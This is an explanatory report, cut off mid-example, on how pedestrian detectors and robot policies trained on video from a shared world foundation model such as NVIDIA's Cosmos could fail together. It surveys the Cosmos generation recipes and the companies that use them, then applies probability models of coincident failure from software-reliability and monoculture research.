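# Common-mode failures when many developers train on the output of the same world foundation model

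## What a world foundation model is and what developers share when they use one

A world foundation model is a large neural network trained on video and other sensor data to generate or predict how a physical scene looks and changes. Others can adapt it for their own uses. Developers of self-driving vehicles and robots can use one to make synthetic training video of streets, rooms and warehouses. A world foundation model used this way is a *generator*, and a perception or control model that learns partly from its output is a *downstream model*. If several companies use the same generator, their products may fail in the same way because their downstream models learned from video with the same gaps or mistakes.

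The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes one such family, called Cosmos, that anyone can download. The models take text, images, video and movement data as input and generate video of what happens next in the scene. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3, the current generation, on 20 trillion tokens (the small units into which software splits data), including nearly a billion images and 400 million real and synthetic videos. The training data also includes records of what people and robots did, which sets the model apart from an ordinary video generator. *Cosmos 3* (2026) explains that the model can take a steering command or a gripper's movement and generate the frames that should follow.

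Cosmos makes video by removing noise. *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the training rule for Cosmos-Predict2.5, the version it builds on. A real video in compressed form, z₀, is mixed with random noise of the same size, ε, to give z_t = tε + (1 − t)z₀, where t is between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, t and a text description, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the video to the noise. To generate a video, the software starts from pure noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction backwards to t = 0, where a clean video remains. Fresh noise gives a different video each time, but all of them reflect the same training footage.

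Text alone gives loose control over what appears where. Developers who need more can add a control video, which shows only outlines or distances, and the generator fills in a photorealistic scene to match. This "video transfer" makes the output useful as labeled data.

### From a simulated street to a pedestrian detector

*HelloWorld* (2026) points out that recorded footage cannot show how the same scene would look with the traffic arranged differently, or what a rare situation looks like before anybody has collected enough examples. A company that wants its cars to notice pedestrians stepping off the curb on rainy nights can wait to film such scenes and pay people to draw a box around each pedestrian in each frame, or it can generate the scenes.

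Two recipes from NVIDIA staff together show how this works. *Synthetic Data Generation (SDG) for Traffic Scenarios*, by Ladenburg and Jothi, starts with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The developer supplies a 3D map, a log of how each car and pedestrian moves, and the camera positions. CARLA replays the log and outputs the color picture, the distance to each surface, a mask showing what kind of object each pixel belongs to, and a box around each road user. The boxes are exact because the simulation sets every road user's position. But the picture looks like a video game, and models trained on such pictures do worse on real streets.

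Next, one model captions the simulated video, a language model rewrites the caption to add rain or darkness without changing anything else, and Cosmos Transfer 2.5 generates photorealistic video from the new caption and the simulator's outlines. Ladenburg and Jothi's sample settings list five kinds of weather, nine of light and five of road surface. The software picks one of each at random, which gives 225 possible combinations per scene. The developer then lays the simulator's boxes over the new video, so nobody has to label it by hand.

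All of this depends on the pedestrian still being where the box is after repainting. Ji and Jin, in *Cosmos Transfer 2.5 Sim2Real for Simulator Videos*, report that positions, boxes and class labels stayed valid across 18 repainted variants of one scene. That was the vendor's own demonstration on a single intersection, and it focused on a car driving the wrong way, a larger object than a pedestrian in the rain. Some newer models leave more of the geometry to the simulator. O'Shei (2026), in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, reports that in one NVIDIA released in November 2026, a conventional physics simulator computes contacts, depth and object boundaries, and the network produces only the camera view.

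The rest is ordinary training. The detector predicts boxes for each image, and the training software adjusts the detector's weights to bring those boxes closer to the labels. Entezari, Verma and colleagues did this in *Cosmos Transfer Weather Augmentation for Intelligent Transportation System (ITS) Images*, using about 12,000 real traffic images and 84,000 generated ones, so seven in eight images were generated. They made the generated images by repainting daylight scenes from real cameras rather than simulated scenes. Detection of people and cars improved on all three public bad-weather test sets they tried.

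The benefit varies a good deal. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, found that generated clips raised a lane detector's score in fog by 9.4 percent when added to 2,000 real clips, but by only 2.4 percent when added to 20,000. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) reports that the advantage of earlier synthetic-data methods became negligible when the baseline model trained for twice as many passes over the real data, although the paper's own method still helped. If these results generalize, companies with little footage of their own have the most to gain from a shared generator and would rely on it most.

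### How a generator can cause a blind spot

A blind spot is a type of situation in which a model errs far more often than it does on average. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall but one in five of those walking under an open umbrella, and one pedestrian in 2,000 is walking under one. The umbrella cases then account for one miss per 10,000 pedestrians, or a tenth of all misses, so a test that reports only the average will barely show them.

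A generator can cause this by leaving the situation out. It may leave out umbrellas, for example, because the recipes change only the weather and the light. Ren and colleagues instruct the language model that rewrites captions to keep the scene and the actions the same, and Entezari and colleagues forbid it to add objects that the original caption lacks. If a dry afternoon is changed to a downpour under those rules, the people in it should still be walking without umbrellas. The umbrella example is conjecture, but the mechanism is general. Combinations of conditions can also be missing. Ren and colleagues' seven variants list rain and night separately, so a rainy night seems to appear only where the original drive took place in the dark. Developers want generators to supply extreme weather and accidents, but Ren and colleagues note that generative models often produce these events rarely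 or badly because real footage contains so few examples.

The other way is to show the situation wrongly. Entezari and colleagues give the generator a list of faults to avoid, including pedestrians that are "misshapen, duplicated, or misplaced". A mismatch between picture and label can do more harm than an ugly picture. If the repainting removes a pedestrian, the pedestrian's box now marks empty wet asphalt. If it adds a pedestrian without a box, training pushes the detector to treat that person as background.

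Developers know about this problem. Ning and colleagues write that altered lanes or vehicles would invalidate the original labels, and they train their model with a reward for keeping lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in place. They run that check without changing the weather, because rain and snow hide objects and make the comparison unreliable. This makes fidelity hardest to verify in the conditions that developers most want to generate. Ren and colleagues instead use a vision-language model to check each finished clip for faults such as vanishing objects and distorted shapes, and they discarded 3 percent of clips as a result. The model's published instructions cover how the video looks but not whether it matches the boxes, so the filter would probably miss a pedestrian who is absent from the first frame onward.

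None of this guarantees a blind spot in the finished product. The real footage in the mix may contain plenty of umbrellas.

### Four ways of sharing

Computer scientists call the wider pattern algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan used the term in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) extended it to systems that share components such as training data. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where a single unexpected shock can ruin a uniform crop, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) warns that this analogy alone doesn't show that monoculture is bad.

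Developers who use generators share the most when they train on the same released dataset. Ren and colleagues released 81,802 generated clips, each about four seconds long, made from 5,843 real ones. Two companies that download this dataset get the same images and labels, including any mistakes in them.

Companies can also sample from the same unmodified generator. Their clips will differ because they write their own prompts, build their own scenes and start from different noise, but the clips will still share the generator's tendencies. If the generator draws headlights on wet roads too dim, it will do so for every company. A company can fill some gaps by prompting for what is missing, if it knows what is missing and the generator can draw it.

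Developers share less when each company fine-tunes its own copy of the model, which means training it further on the company's own footage, and samples from that copy. Ren and colleagues made a separate version for the public dataset of Waymo, the robotaxi company, and they supply a script that converts other data for the same purpose. Ning and colleagues' weather model is another adapted version of Cosmos. How much such copies differ presumably depends on how much of the network changes. When Ren and colleagues taught their model to follow a street layout, they froze the base network and trained only the added control branches, so copies made that way keep an identical base network. A developer who retrains the whole network on a large private archive may end up with a much less similar model.

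A developer can also skip the generated video and use the generator's weights as the starting point for a control policy, the model that decides how a vehicle or robot moves. *Cosmos 3* describes a robot policy made this way and says that specialized versions retain "a common world representation", which it presents as a strength.

The question of what developers inherit from one generator's output mainly concerns the shared dataset, the shared generator and its fine-tuned copies. In these cases, the generated video links companies that can otherwise use different cameras, network designs and real footage. A policy that starts from the generator's weights adds a further dependence, because part of the generator then runs inside the product. Removing bad clips from the training data does not remove this dependence. If two such policies made the same error, it would also be hard to tell whether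 the training video or the inherited weights caused it.

In practice, developers may share more than any of these four descriptions suggests. Those who follow the published recipes can end up with the same simulated pedestrians, captioning model, weather options and filter. CARLA's *AI Rendering* page points the simulator's users to Cosmos Transfer, and NVIDIA (2026) now packages the steps as five blueprints that a coding agent can run from two prompts. A rival generator could also share parts with Cosmos 3, whose Nano and Super versions start from the weights of Qwen3-VL and reuse the video encoder of Wan2.2, both from the Chinese company Alibaba.

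### Same input, same time, same cause

Two hypothetical driverless taxi companies, Alder in Rotterdam and Birch in Seattle, have trained their pedestrian detectors partly on clips from the same generator, which never draws open umbrellas. In November an Alder taxi brakes late for a woman crossing a dark street under a large black umbrella, and in March a Birch taxi does the same for a man with an umbrella outside a theater.

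This is a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail in the same way because of something they share. The taxis failed four months apart and on different inputs, since each taxi's camera recorded a different person on a different street. The harm still adds up, but investigators in each city would see one isolated accident.

A coincident failure is one in which two or more systems fail on the same input, whatever the reason. An engineer could look for one by replaying the Alder taxi's recording through Birch's software. If Birch's detector also misses the woman, the generator may be the cause, but the cause may also be glare so strong that no detector would have picked her out. Coincident failures are convenient to study because a researcher can run many models on one test set and count how often they fail together. A count well above the number expected by chance suggests a common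 cause but doesn't prove one.

Failures can happen at the same time without sharing a cause. On one stormy evening, an Alder taxi might miss an umbrella while a Birch taxi stops because water has got into a sensor, and neither failure would have anything to do with the generator. Timing does affect how much developers can do about a common-mode failure. In the umbrella case, Alder's accident came four months before Birch's and could have served as a warning if Alder had published the details and someone at Birch had recognized the cause. If both cities had had their first wet night of the season in the same week, Birch would not have had those four months.

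To establish the cause, someone would have to retrain both detectors without the generator's clips, or with umbrellas added to those clips, and see whether the misses go away in both.

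## How many developers share the same models: the public record

It is hard to find out which real companies share a generator, because most public information about who uses Cosmos comes from NVIDIA, which benefits from a long list of users. In August 2026 its list had 40 names. NVIDIA has described only a few of those companies as training on generated video, and has announced no figures for how much any of them uses.

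### Cosmos from January 2025 to November 2026

NVIDIA presented the first Cosmos models at the CES trade show in January 2025, in versions with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In March, NVIDIA (2025) added Cosmos Transfer, which repaints simulated scenes, and announced new versions of Cosmos Predict, which continues a scene from text, images or video.

Newer versions soon replaced these models. According to NVIDIA's fact sheet *LLM Info* (2026), the earlier ones remain available, and NVIDIA still hosts the first version of Transfer alongside version 2.5. Two companies that both "use Cosmos" may therefore be using networks that were released more than a year apart and have different faults.

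Cosmos 3 went online on May 31, 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) announced it the next day. It does the work of several earlier models, which NVIDIA presents as a reason to use one model family throughout. If a company uses Cosmos 3 both to generate clips and to check them, the checks depend on the same model as the clips, and a fault that the model cannot recognize may get through. However, the two jobs use separate sets of weights, so they may have different weaknesses.

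The license, OpenMDW-1.1 from the Linux Foundation, lets developers adapt the model with their own data. They can run it on their own hardware, where outsiders cannot see how they use it. NVIDIA's *10M Downloads and Counting* reports 10 million downloads of Cosmos models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But a student's download counts the same as a carmaker's, and one company can download a model many times.

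With Cosmos 3, NVIDIA released five synthetic datasets, covering driving, warehouses, robots, people and physical interactions. Most of the data comes from conventional simulators rather than from Cosmos 3 itself, but NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on these datasets and suggests using them to train other models too. The driving set has 264,000 clips of about 20 seconds each, and a third of them, about 88,000, are in categories involving pedestrians. According to *Cosmos 3*, the whole driving set uses eight pedestrian figures and three pedestrian animations. If none of the eight figures uses a wheelchair, none of the pedestrian clips shows a wheelchair user. The set of human scenes has 4,050 figures, but a developer who downloads only the driving set doesn't get them.

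In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) listed a Cosmos 3.5 and introduced Cosmos Data Factory, the tools behind the two-prompt blueprints. On November 5, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) announced further models. O’Shei counts four, each with 16 billion parameters and an OpenMDW license. One of them predicts what a two-armed robot's cameras will see after each command.

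Developers can use such models for testing as well as training. Briski recommends NVIDIA's simulation models for evaluating how vehicles and robots behave before deployment. A company that trains and tests with the same generator may never discover a situation that the generator cannot produce.

Price is unlikely to hold back adoption. According to NVIDIA's own figures, reported in 商傳媒's *輝達推 Cosmos 數據工廠 實體 AI 訓練成本大砍逾四成* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Data Factory makes about 130 labeled clips of rare driving situations a day, at about $2.66 each. Even a small company could afford ten thousand clips, which would cost less than $27,000, although they would take 11 weeks to make at that rate.

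### Who uses Cosmos, and for what

When Cosmos was new, NVIDIA named four transportation companies, and only one of them, the toolmaker Foretellix, planned to generate training data with it. Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, would use Cosmos to search and curate video. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, was evaluating it for finding rare scenarios for safety testing. Uber was contributing driving data.

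A company that uses Cosmos to find cyclists in its own archive still trains on real cyclists, so it would not learn from any errors Cosmos makes when generating bicycles. It might still miss the cyclists that Cosmos fails to recognize, and another company searching with the same model might miss similar ones.

The table shows what NVIDIA has reported about some of the named users. The July 2026 entries come from its announcement that Cosmos was expanding to Japanese industry (NVIDIA, 2026).

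| Company | Reported use | Trains on generated video? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X (humanoid robots) | Uses Predict and Transfer to train its NEO Gamma robot | Yes | NVIDIA, March 2025 |
| Skild AI (robot control software) | Uses Transfer to augment synthetic datasets | Yes | NVIDIA, March 2025 |
| Agility Robotics | Will generate synthetic data on a large scale to train robot models | Planned | NVIDIA, March 2025 |
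| Foretellix (tools for vehicle developers) | Will generate test scenarios and training data | Planned | NVIDIA, January 2025 |
| Parallel Domain (sensor simulation) | Varies conditions such as weather and lighting in its simulations | Unclear | NVIDIA, March 2025 |
| Nexar, Oxa | Use Predict to advance their driving systems | Unclear | NVIDIA, March 2025 |
| Uber | Among the first to adopt Cosmos for richer training data | Unclear | NVIDIA, March 2025 |
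| Waabi | Will search and curate video | Not reported | NVIDIA, January 2025 |
| Wayve | Evaluating Cosmos for finding rare scenarios | Not reported | NVIDIA, January 2025 |
| Mujin, Telexistence, Kubota | Exploring Cosmos or products based on it | Not reported | NVIDIA, July 2026 |
| Li Auto, Xiaomi, Afari | "Building on" Cosmos for self-driving vehicles | Unclear | NVIDIA, August 2026 |
| Porsche, ANYbotics, Zalando, CEVA Logistics, Siemens | Create training datasets with Data Factory | Likely | Briski, October 2026 |

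The clearest cases, 1X and Skild AI, are both in robotics. No company that develops self-driving vehicles has an equally specific entry. Porsche comes closest, but Data Factory also sorts and labels real footage. It can also generate pictures of product defects, so Porsche could be using it to inspect paintwork.

Many of the 40 names on NVIDIA's August list come with even less detail. General Motors, Gatik and PlusAI, for instance, are listed without any description of what they do with Cosmos. The companies' own statements would be better evidence. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said in NVIDIA's March 2025 release that Cosmos could extend the company's photorealistic training data beyond what it can feasibly collect. He was describing a possible future use, so his comment does not establish that Agility's robots have since learned from Cosmos video.

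NVIDIA's announcements also mix Cosmos with its other products. The Japanese company Enactic intends to join NVIDIA's Cosmos Coalition, a group of companies working on open world models, but it is fine-tuning GR00T, a separate NVIDIA model for robot control. None of the announcements in the table describes a vehicle or robot company fine-tuning the generator on its own footage, though some of the companies "building on" Cosmos may well be doing so.

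The list may exaggerate sharing in these ways, but it could also miss some. Foretellix supplies tools to vehicle developers, and Parallel Domain simulates the output of their sensors. A carmaker that buys repainted clips from a supplier could be training on Cosmos video without appearing on NVIDIA's list, and might not know which generator made the clips. Two carmakers with different suppliers could depend on the same generator without either having chosen it.

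### Developers with their own world models

Waymo, Wayve and Tesla are not on the August list. They may still use Cosmos, but each has a world model of its own. Wayve has published a series of driving world models called GAIA since 2023. In October 2025 Tesla described a neural simulator trained on video from its cars. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3 from Google DeepMind, a sister company.

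These models limit how far a fault in Cosmos could spread. If Waymo generates its scenes with its own model, a pedestrian that Cosmos draws badly should never enter Waymo's training data. But this protection depends on what the in-house model is built on. A fault in Genie 3 could reach Waymo and any other developer that builds on Genie 3.

A company with an in-house model may also use someone else's. 1X has developed its own world model, yet it is one of the two clearest Cosmos users in the table. A model that belongs to one developer can also affect several brands. Wayve sells its driving software to carmakers, so a blind spot from its GAIA model would appear in different makes of car, although only Wayve would have trained on the video.

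Companies that want an open model can also choose one from another supplier, such as Alibaba's Wan2.2. It is uncertain how independent the alternatives will remain. Three of the Cosmos Coalition's six founding members, Black Forest Labs, LTX and Runway, make image or video generators. Members can contribute models and evaluation methods, and they can use Cosmos 3 technology and NVIDIA's computers for training. In July, 22 Japanese organizations said they also intended to join, including Honda's research arm and the self-driving software company TIER IV.

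The coalition could reduce shared faults if members find and fix problems in each other's models. It could also make competing generators more alike, because members may start from the same weights or judge their work by the same tests. Membership alone does not show which is happening, or whether Runway's and LTX's current generators contain anything from Cosmos.

### Shared parts under different names

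NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 and Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, a version of Alibaba's generator, are known to share the encoder that compresses video. NVIDIA took the encoder from Wan2.2-TI2V-5B and kept it frozen while training Cosmos 3, so a developer who switches from Cosmos 3 to that version of Wan2.2 still uses the same encoder.

The encoder reduces each block of 16 by 16 pixels to one position on a grid and combines groups of four frames. A frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels becomes a grid of 80 by 45. A distant pedestrian 16 pixels wide and 48 pixels high would fill about three positions. Each position holds many numbers, so the compression may preserve the pedestrian well. But if the encoder tends to smear small figures that move quickly, both generators would learn from smeared figures, and switching between them would not help.

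*Cosmos 3* describes how NVIDIA used Alibaba's Qwen models, which work with text and images, to help prepare the training data. NVIDIA used one to find near-duplicate images and fine-tuned two more to write captions for images and videos. A generator learns from captions which words go with which pictures. If the captioning model often overlooked walking sticks, the generator might respond poorly to a prompt that asks for one, even though its training footage contained plenty. Another generator trained on captions from the same Qwen model could have the same difficulty. To reduce omissions, NVIDIA replaced free descriptions with a fixed list of things to record.

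NVIDIA also used outside models to teach Cosmos 3 to follow a control video. It estimated distances with Video Depth Anything and marked out objects with SAMv2. Both tools are open, so other developers can use them for the same purpose. If SAMv2 fails to separate a person from the background, that person has no outline of their own in the control video, whichever generator receives it.

Successive versions of Cosmos also share training data. Cosmos 3 learned to follow street layouts from the driving dataset that Ren and colleagues gathered for Cosmos-Drive-Dreams. It holds 1.1 million samples, each with seven camera views, from 14 geographic regions, including the United States, Germany and Japan. If a kind of street is missing from this dataset, upgrading to the newer model might not fill the gap, although Cosmos 3 was also trained on hundreds of millions of other clips.

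In the middle stage of training, 36 percent of the images used to train Cosmos 3 for generation were synthetic. The part of the model that interprets scenes also learned from simulated traffic collisions that Cosmos Transfer 2.5 had restyled. These supplied only 3,400 of the 2.2 million training samples, all questions about pairs of vehicles, but they show how one model's output can end up in a later model's training data. NVIDIA's *Synthetic Data is having a moment at GTC 2026* promotes the same loop, saying that better models make better data, which trains better models.

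Developers who keep the default settings of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 also share a safety filter that blurs faces in the generated video. The blurring probably has little effect on a detector that looks for whole pedestrians, but it could have more on a delivery robot that has to judge from a person's gaze whether they have seen it. A developer can turn the filter off, but would first have to realize that it affects the training data.

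A company can even use Cosmos without setting out to generate anything. NVIDIA's *Physical AI at NeurIPS 2025* describes Omniverse NuRec Fixer, which uses Cosmos Predict to repair blurs and holes in 3D scenes reconstructed from recordings. Its users might reasonably say that they work with real streets, although Cosmos generated the parts that the cameras missed.

NVIDIA's own driving software adds a more direct link. According to Briski, the company built Alpamayo 2 Edge on Cosmos. The model runs on a vehicle's onboard computer and plans the vehicle's movements. Carmakers that adopt it would share part of the driving system itself.

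### The missing share of generated data

None of this shows how much any company's product depends on Cosmos. The most useful figure would be the share of the product's training data that is generated, but NVIDIA's announcements do not give it for any user. The 36 percent is a share of the images used to train the generator, not of any product's training data. Entezari and colleagues trained their traffic detector mostly on generated images, but that was a demonstration, and a company with a large archive might use far fewer.

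Open models do not necessarily come with a public record of their training data. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1, an earlier driving model, but not its 80,000 hours of training data or its training recipe. Outsiders can therefore test how the model drives but not count the generated clips used to train it.

Even an accurate figure for the overall share of generated data could hide heavy reliance on it in particular situations. Suppose Alder has 10 million real clips and 100,000 generated by Cosmos, so that about 1 percent of its data is generated. It made the generated clips to fill gaps, and 20,000 of them show pedestrians on rainy nights, who appear in only 500 of its real clips. Almost 98 percent of the clips from which its taxis' detector learns about pedestrians on rainy nights would then come from Cosmos.

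A useful disclosure would therefore give the share of training data that came from the generator for each important kind of situation, along with the generator's version and any fine-tuning. Proposals to make developers disclose where their data came from could produce these figures. Without them, an investigator who finds two companies on NVIDIA's list cannot tell whether both trained their detectors on scenes of pedestrians in the rain from the same source.

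## What probability theory says about models with a shared source

If Alder's and Birch's detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both should miss the same pedestrian once in a million. Researchers studying aircraft software showed in the 1980s that multiplying failure rates this way usually underestimates joint failures, even for programs written by people who have never met. Their result is the baseline for judging how many more joint failures a shared generator causes.

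### Why separately written programs fail together

To guard against bugs, an engineer can have several teams write the same program separately, run every version on each input and take a majority vote. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how often such versions would fail together. They defined θ(x) as the proportion of all the programs teams might write to one specification that fail on input x. For pedestrian detectors, x would be a recording that shows a pedestrian, and θ(x) would be the proportion of detectors that miss them.

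Pick two of these programs at random and run both on x. The teams worked separately, so the chance that both fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next, so the useful figure is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. If E[ ] stands for that average, one program fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The gap between E[θ²] and (E[θ])² is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs and can never be negative:

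E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) ≥ (E[θ])²

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the right answer only if every input is equally hard.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five possible inputs. One input makes up 99 percent of use and causes no program to fail. The other four each cause between 10 and 70 percent of programs to fail. A single program fails with probability 0.0058, so if two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.000034. The actual probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. If one program fails on an input, the other fails on it too with probability 0.64, because the first failure is a strong sign that the input was one of the hard ones.

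A low average error rate does not prevent programs from failing together. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 98.98 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. In the example, achieving that rate takes seventeen versions. On any input where more than half of all programs fail, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

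Knight and Leveson confirmed the basic prediction in a 1980s experiment with 27 separately written programs, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same result for programs written by AI agents.

So even if Alder's and Birch's detectors fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, that alone is not evidence of a shared generator. A better baseline is the joint failure rate of two developers who have the same task but different training data.

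The formula also describes an average over all pairs of programs that teams might have written. A particular pair may have no failures in common. Eckhardt and Lee compare drawing conclusions from one pair to calling a coin biased after two heads in two tosses. Estimating θ(x) for one recording would take many separately developed detectors.

### Developers who work differently

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the assumption that all teams work in the same way. Teams that use different programming languages or testing methods may find different inputs hard. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the failure probabilities under methods A and B, the chance that one program of each kind fails on the same input is

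E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard under both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other, and then the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

Suppose half the recordings in a test show pedestrians at night and half show them in daytime fog. A camera-based detector misses 2 percent of the people at night and 0.2 percent in the fog. A detector based on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, misses 0.2 percent at night and 2 percent in the fog. Each misses 1.1 percent overall, so if two detectors' misses were independent, both would miss the same person 121 times per million. Two separately trained camera detectors would have 202 joint misses per million, while a camera detector and a lidar detector would have 40.

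Few developers could count on a result that good. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Developers can more safely expect a smaller benefit. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative, a mixed pair never fails together more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair.

Pairing two different methods can still produce more joint misses than using one method twice if the second method is worse. Suppose method A misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in every kind of scene, so two A detectors both miss the same person once in a million. Method B never errs in half the scenes but misses one person in 50 in the rest. An A detector and a B detector then both miss the same person ten times in a million. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses can beat a pair that uses the best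 method twice.

A shared generator reduces this kind of diversity, because the scenes it renders badly may become hard for the models of every developer who trains on them.

### When the shared dataset leaves something out

Eckhardt and Lee's teams worked separately, whereas developers who download the same dataset share a starting point. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether one dataset can produce k accurate models that rarely all fail together. They study the probability of conjunctive error, the event that all k models are wrong on the same input, both for each input x and on average.

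Let q_x be the probability that a training run on a fresh dataset produces a model that is wrong on x. If k developers each had their own independent dataset, all k models would be wrong on x with probability q_x to the power k. For q_x = 0.1 and three developers, that is one in 1,000. If they all train on one dataset, the probability is between one in 1,000 and one in 10.

How likely the models are to fail together depends on what causes the errors. Chance determines which examples end up in the dataset and, through the random seed, such things as a network's starting weights. If the dataset happens to contain no open umbrellas, almost every seed may give a detector that misses people under them, and three training runs are hardly better than one. If it contains enough umbrellas for most seeds to give a good detector, three developers using different seeds will rarely all get a bad one.

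Cohen and colleagues prove that different seeds cannot, in general, make up for missing data. For example, if a rare group makes up a fraction p of the population, a dataset of N independent examples contains no member of the group with probability (1 − p)^N. If one pedestrian in 2,000 is under an umbrella, a dataset of 2,000 pedestrians has a 37 percent chance of including none. Reducing that chance to below 1 percent takes about 9,200 pedestrians, and reducing it to below one in a million takes about 27,600. In general, to reduce the conjunctive error on such an input below γ, the dataset may have to grow in proportion to log(1/γ).

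The k models might avoid this by making different guesses about what is missing, and the harder part of the proof deals with that case. Cohen and colleagues imagine a large set of M items, of which one, chosen at random, has the label "yes" and the rest have the label "no". If the "yes" item is absent from the dataset, every label in the dataset is "no", and any unseen item could be the "yes" item. Each model could answer "yes" for a different group of unseen items, so that one of them might get it right. But to keep its error rate below ε, a model can answer "yes" for at most εM + 1 items. If there are fewer than 1/(2ε) models and M is large enough, their guesses together cover less than half of the unseen items. So when the "yes" item is missing from the data and the models are as accurate as required, there is at least a 50% chance that all of them mislabel it.

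This is a worst case because nothing else in the data gives any clue to the missing item. A detector that has never seen an umbrella may still recognize the legs below it. The theorem shows that shared gaps can cause shared errors that no choice of seeds will fix, but it does not show how often real detectors make such errors.

Generated video could also be a worse case than the theorem assumes. In the theorem, the dataset grows with fresh examples from the real population, where umbrellas are rare but present. If a generator never produces an open umbrella, p is zero in its output, and a developer could add a million clips without getting one. Only real footage, a different generator or a change to this one would help.

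### When different training runs help

Errors that depend on the seed are easier to deal with. Cohen and colleagues use a version of a property called replicability. A training method is ρ-replicable in this sense if, for any given input, two runs with the same seed on independent datasets give the same answer with probability at least 1 − ρ.

Such consistency helps models fail separately. We can see why from a table for one input, with a row for each seed and a column for each possible dataset, where each cell records whether the resulting model is right. If the method is replicable, nearly all the cells in a row agree. Each seed therefore gives a model that is right for most datasets or wrong for most, and if q_x is small, only a few seeds are wrong for most. On a typical dataset, k developers who choose their seeds independently all fail only if nearly all of them pick seeds from those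 few.

If q_x is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of datasets, the conjunctive error (the probability that all k developers fail on x) is at most (2q_x + √ρ)^k. For example, if q_x = 0.05, ρ = 0.0001 and k = 3, then for at least 99 percent of datasets the probability that all three developers fail on x is at most 0.11³, or about 0.0013.

This guarantee may not hold for blind spots, because it requires training to be right on x more than half the time, and a serious gap in the generated data could make that false. Cohen and colleagues show that if training gives an error rate below 1 percent at least 99 percent of the time, then q_x is below one half for at least 96 percent of inputs. A blind spot could lie in the remaining 4 percent. Replicable training can also need far more data, and unless developers want replicability for its own sake, Cohen and colleagues consider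 it more efficient for a small number of them to train on separate samples.

### From shared data to a shared generator

Popov and Littlewood (2004) showed in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* that testing independently written programs with the same tests can make them more likely to fail together. In their model, two teams write programs separately and then remove bugs with a randomly chosen set of tests. If each team uses its own tests, the programs remain independent on any given input x, and both fail with probability ζ(x)², where ζ(x) is the chance that one tested program fails on x. If both use the same tests, the probability is ζ(x)² plus a variance term, which reflects how much the chance of failure on x depends on the choice of tests. The shared tests can miss a bug that both programs have, leaving it in both.

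Shared tests therefore add a second variance to the one that Eckhardt and Lee found. Theirs comes from differences in difficulty between inputs, which make even unconnected programs fail together. The added variance comes from the common influence, which may turn out well or badly for a particular input and so makes connected programs fail together even more often. Popov and Littlewood suggest using the same approach for other things that teams share, such as a wrong instruction sent to all of them. *Extension to models of coincident failure in multiversion software* (Salako, 2012) generalizes the models to developments with one or more common influences.

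Cohen and colleagues derive a similar inequality for models that start from the same pretrained network, or backbone. Let q_{x,B} be the probability that a developer who starts from backbone B ends up with a model that is wrong on x. If k developers work independently from the same B, they all fail with probability E_B[q_{x,B}^k], where E_B is the average over the backbones they might have received. If each has a separately trained backbone, the probability is (E_B[q_{x,B}])^k. A mathematical rule called Jensen's inequality gives

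E_B[q_{x,B}^k] ≥ (E_B[q_{x,B}])^k

For two developers, this is Eckhardt and Lee's formula with backbones in place of inputs. The gap is large if a few backbones are very bad for x and the rest are fine. It is zero if all backbones are equally good for x, even if the developers share a backbone.

This applies to generated video with a generator G in place of the backbone B. If the developers sample their own clips, they share only G. If they download the same clips, the average also has to cover the dataset, and if they follow the same recipe, it also has to cover the captioning model and the filter.

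Applying these results to detectors and driving policies extends the theory. Cohen and colleagues study binary classification, in which a model answers yes or no and each input has one correct answer, and they leave generative tasks to future work. A detector also has to put a box in the right place, and a driving policy chooses among movements that vary in quality. The backbone inequality is the easiest to extend, since it requires only a clear definition of failure, such as missing a pedestrian, and developers whose failures are independent once the generator is fixed. The results about missing data and replicability would need separate proofs for these tasks.

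### An example with three developers

Suppose that a generator mishandles 5 percent of scene types, such as pedestrians under umbrellas. If the generator mishandles a scene type, a developer who trains on its clips ends up with a detector that fails on that scene type with probability 0.4. Otherwise the probability is 0.001. These figures are invented. Each developer's overall chance of failing on a scene type is

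0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.02095

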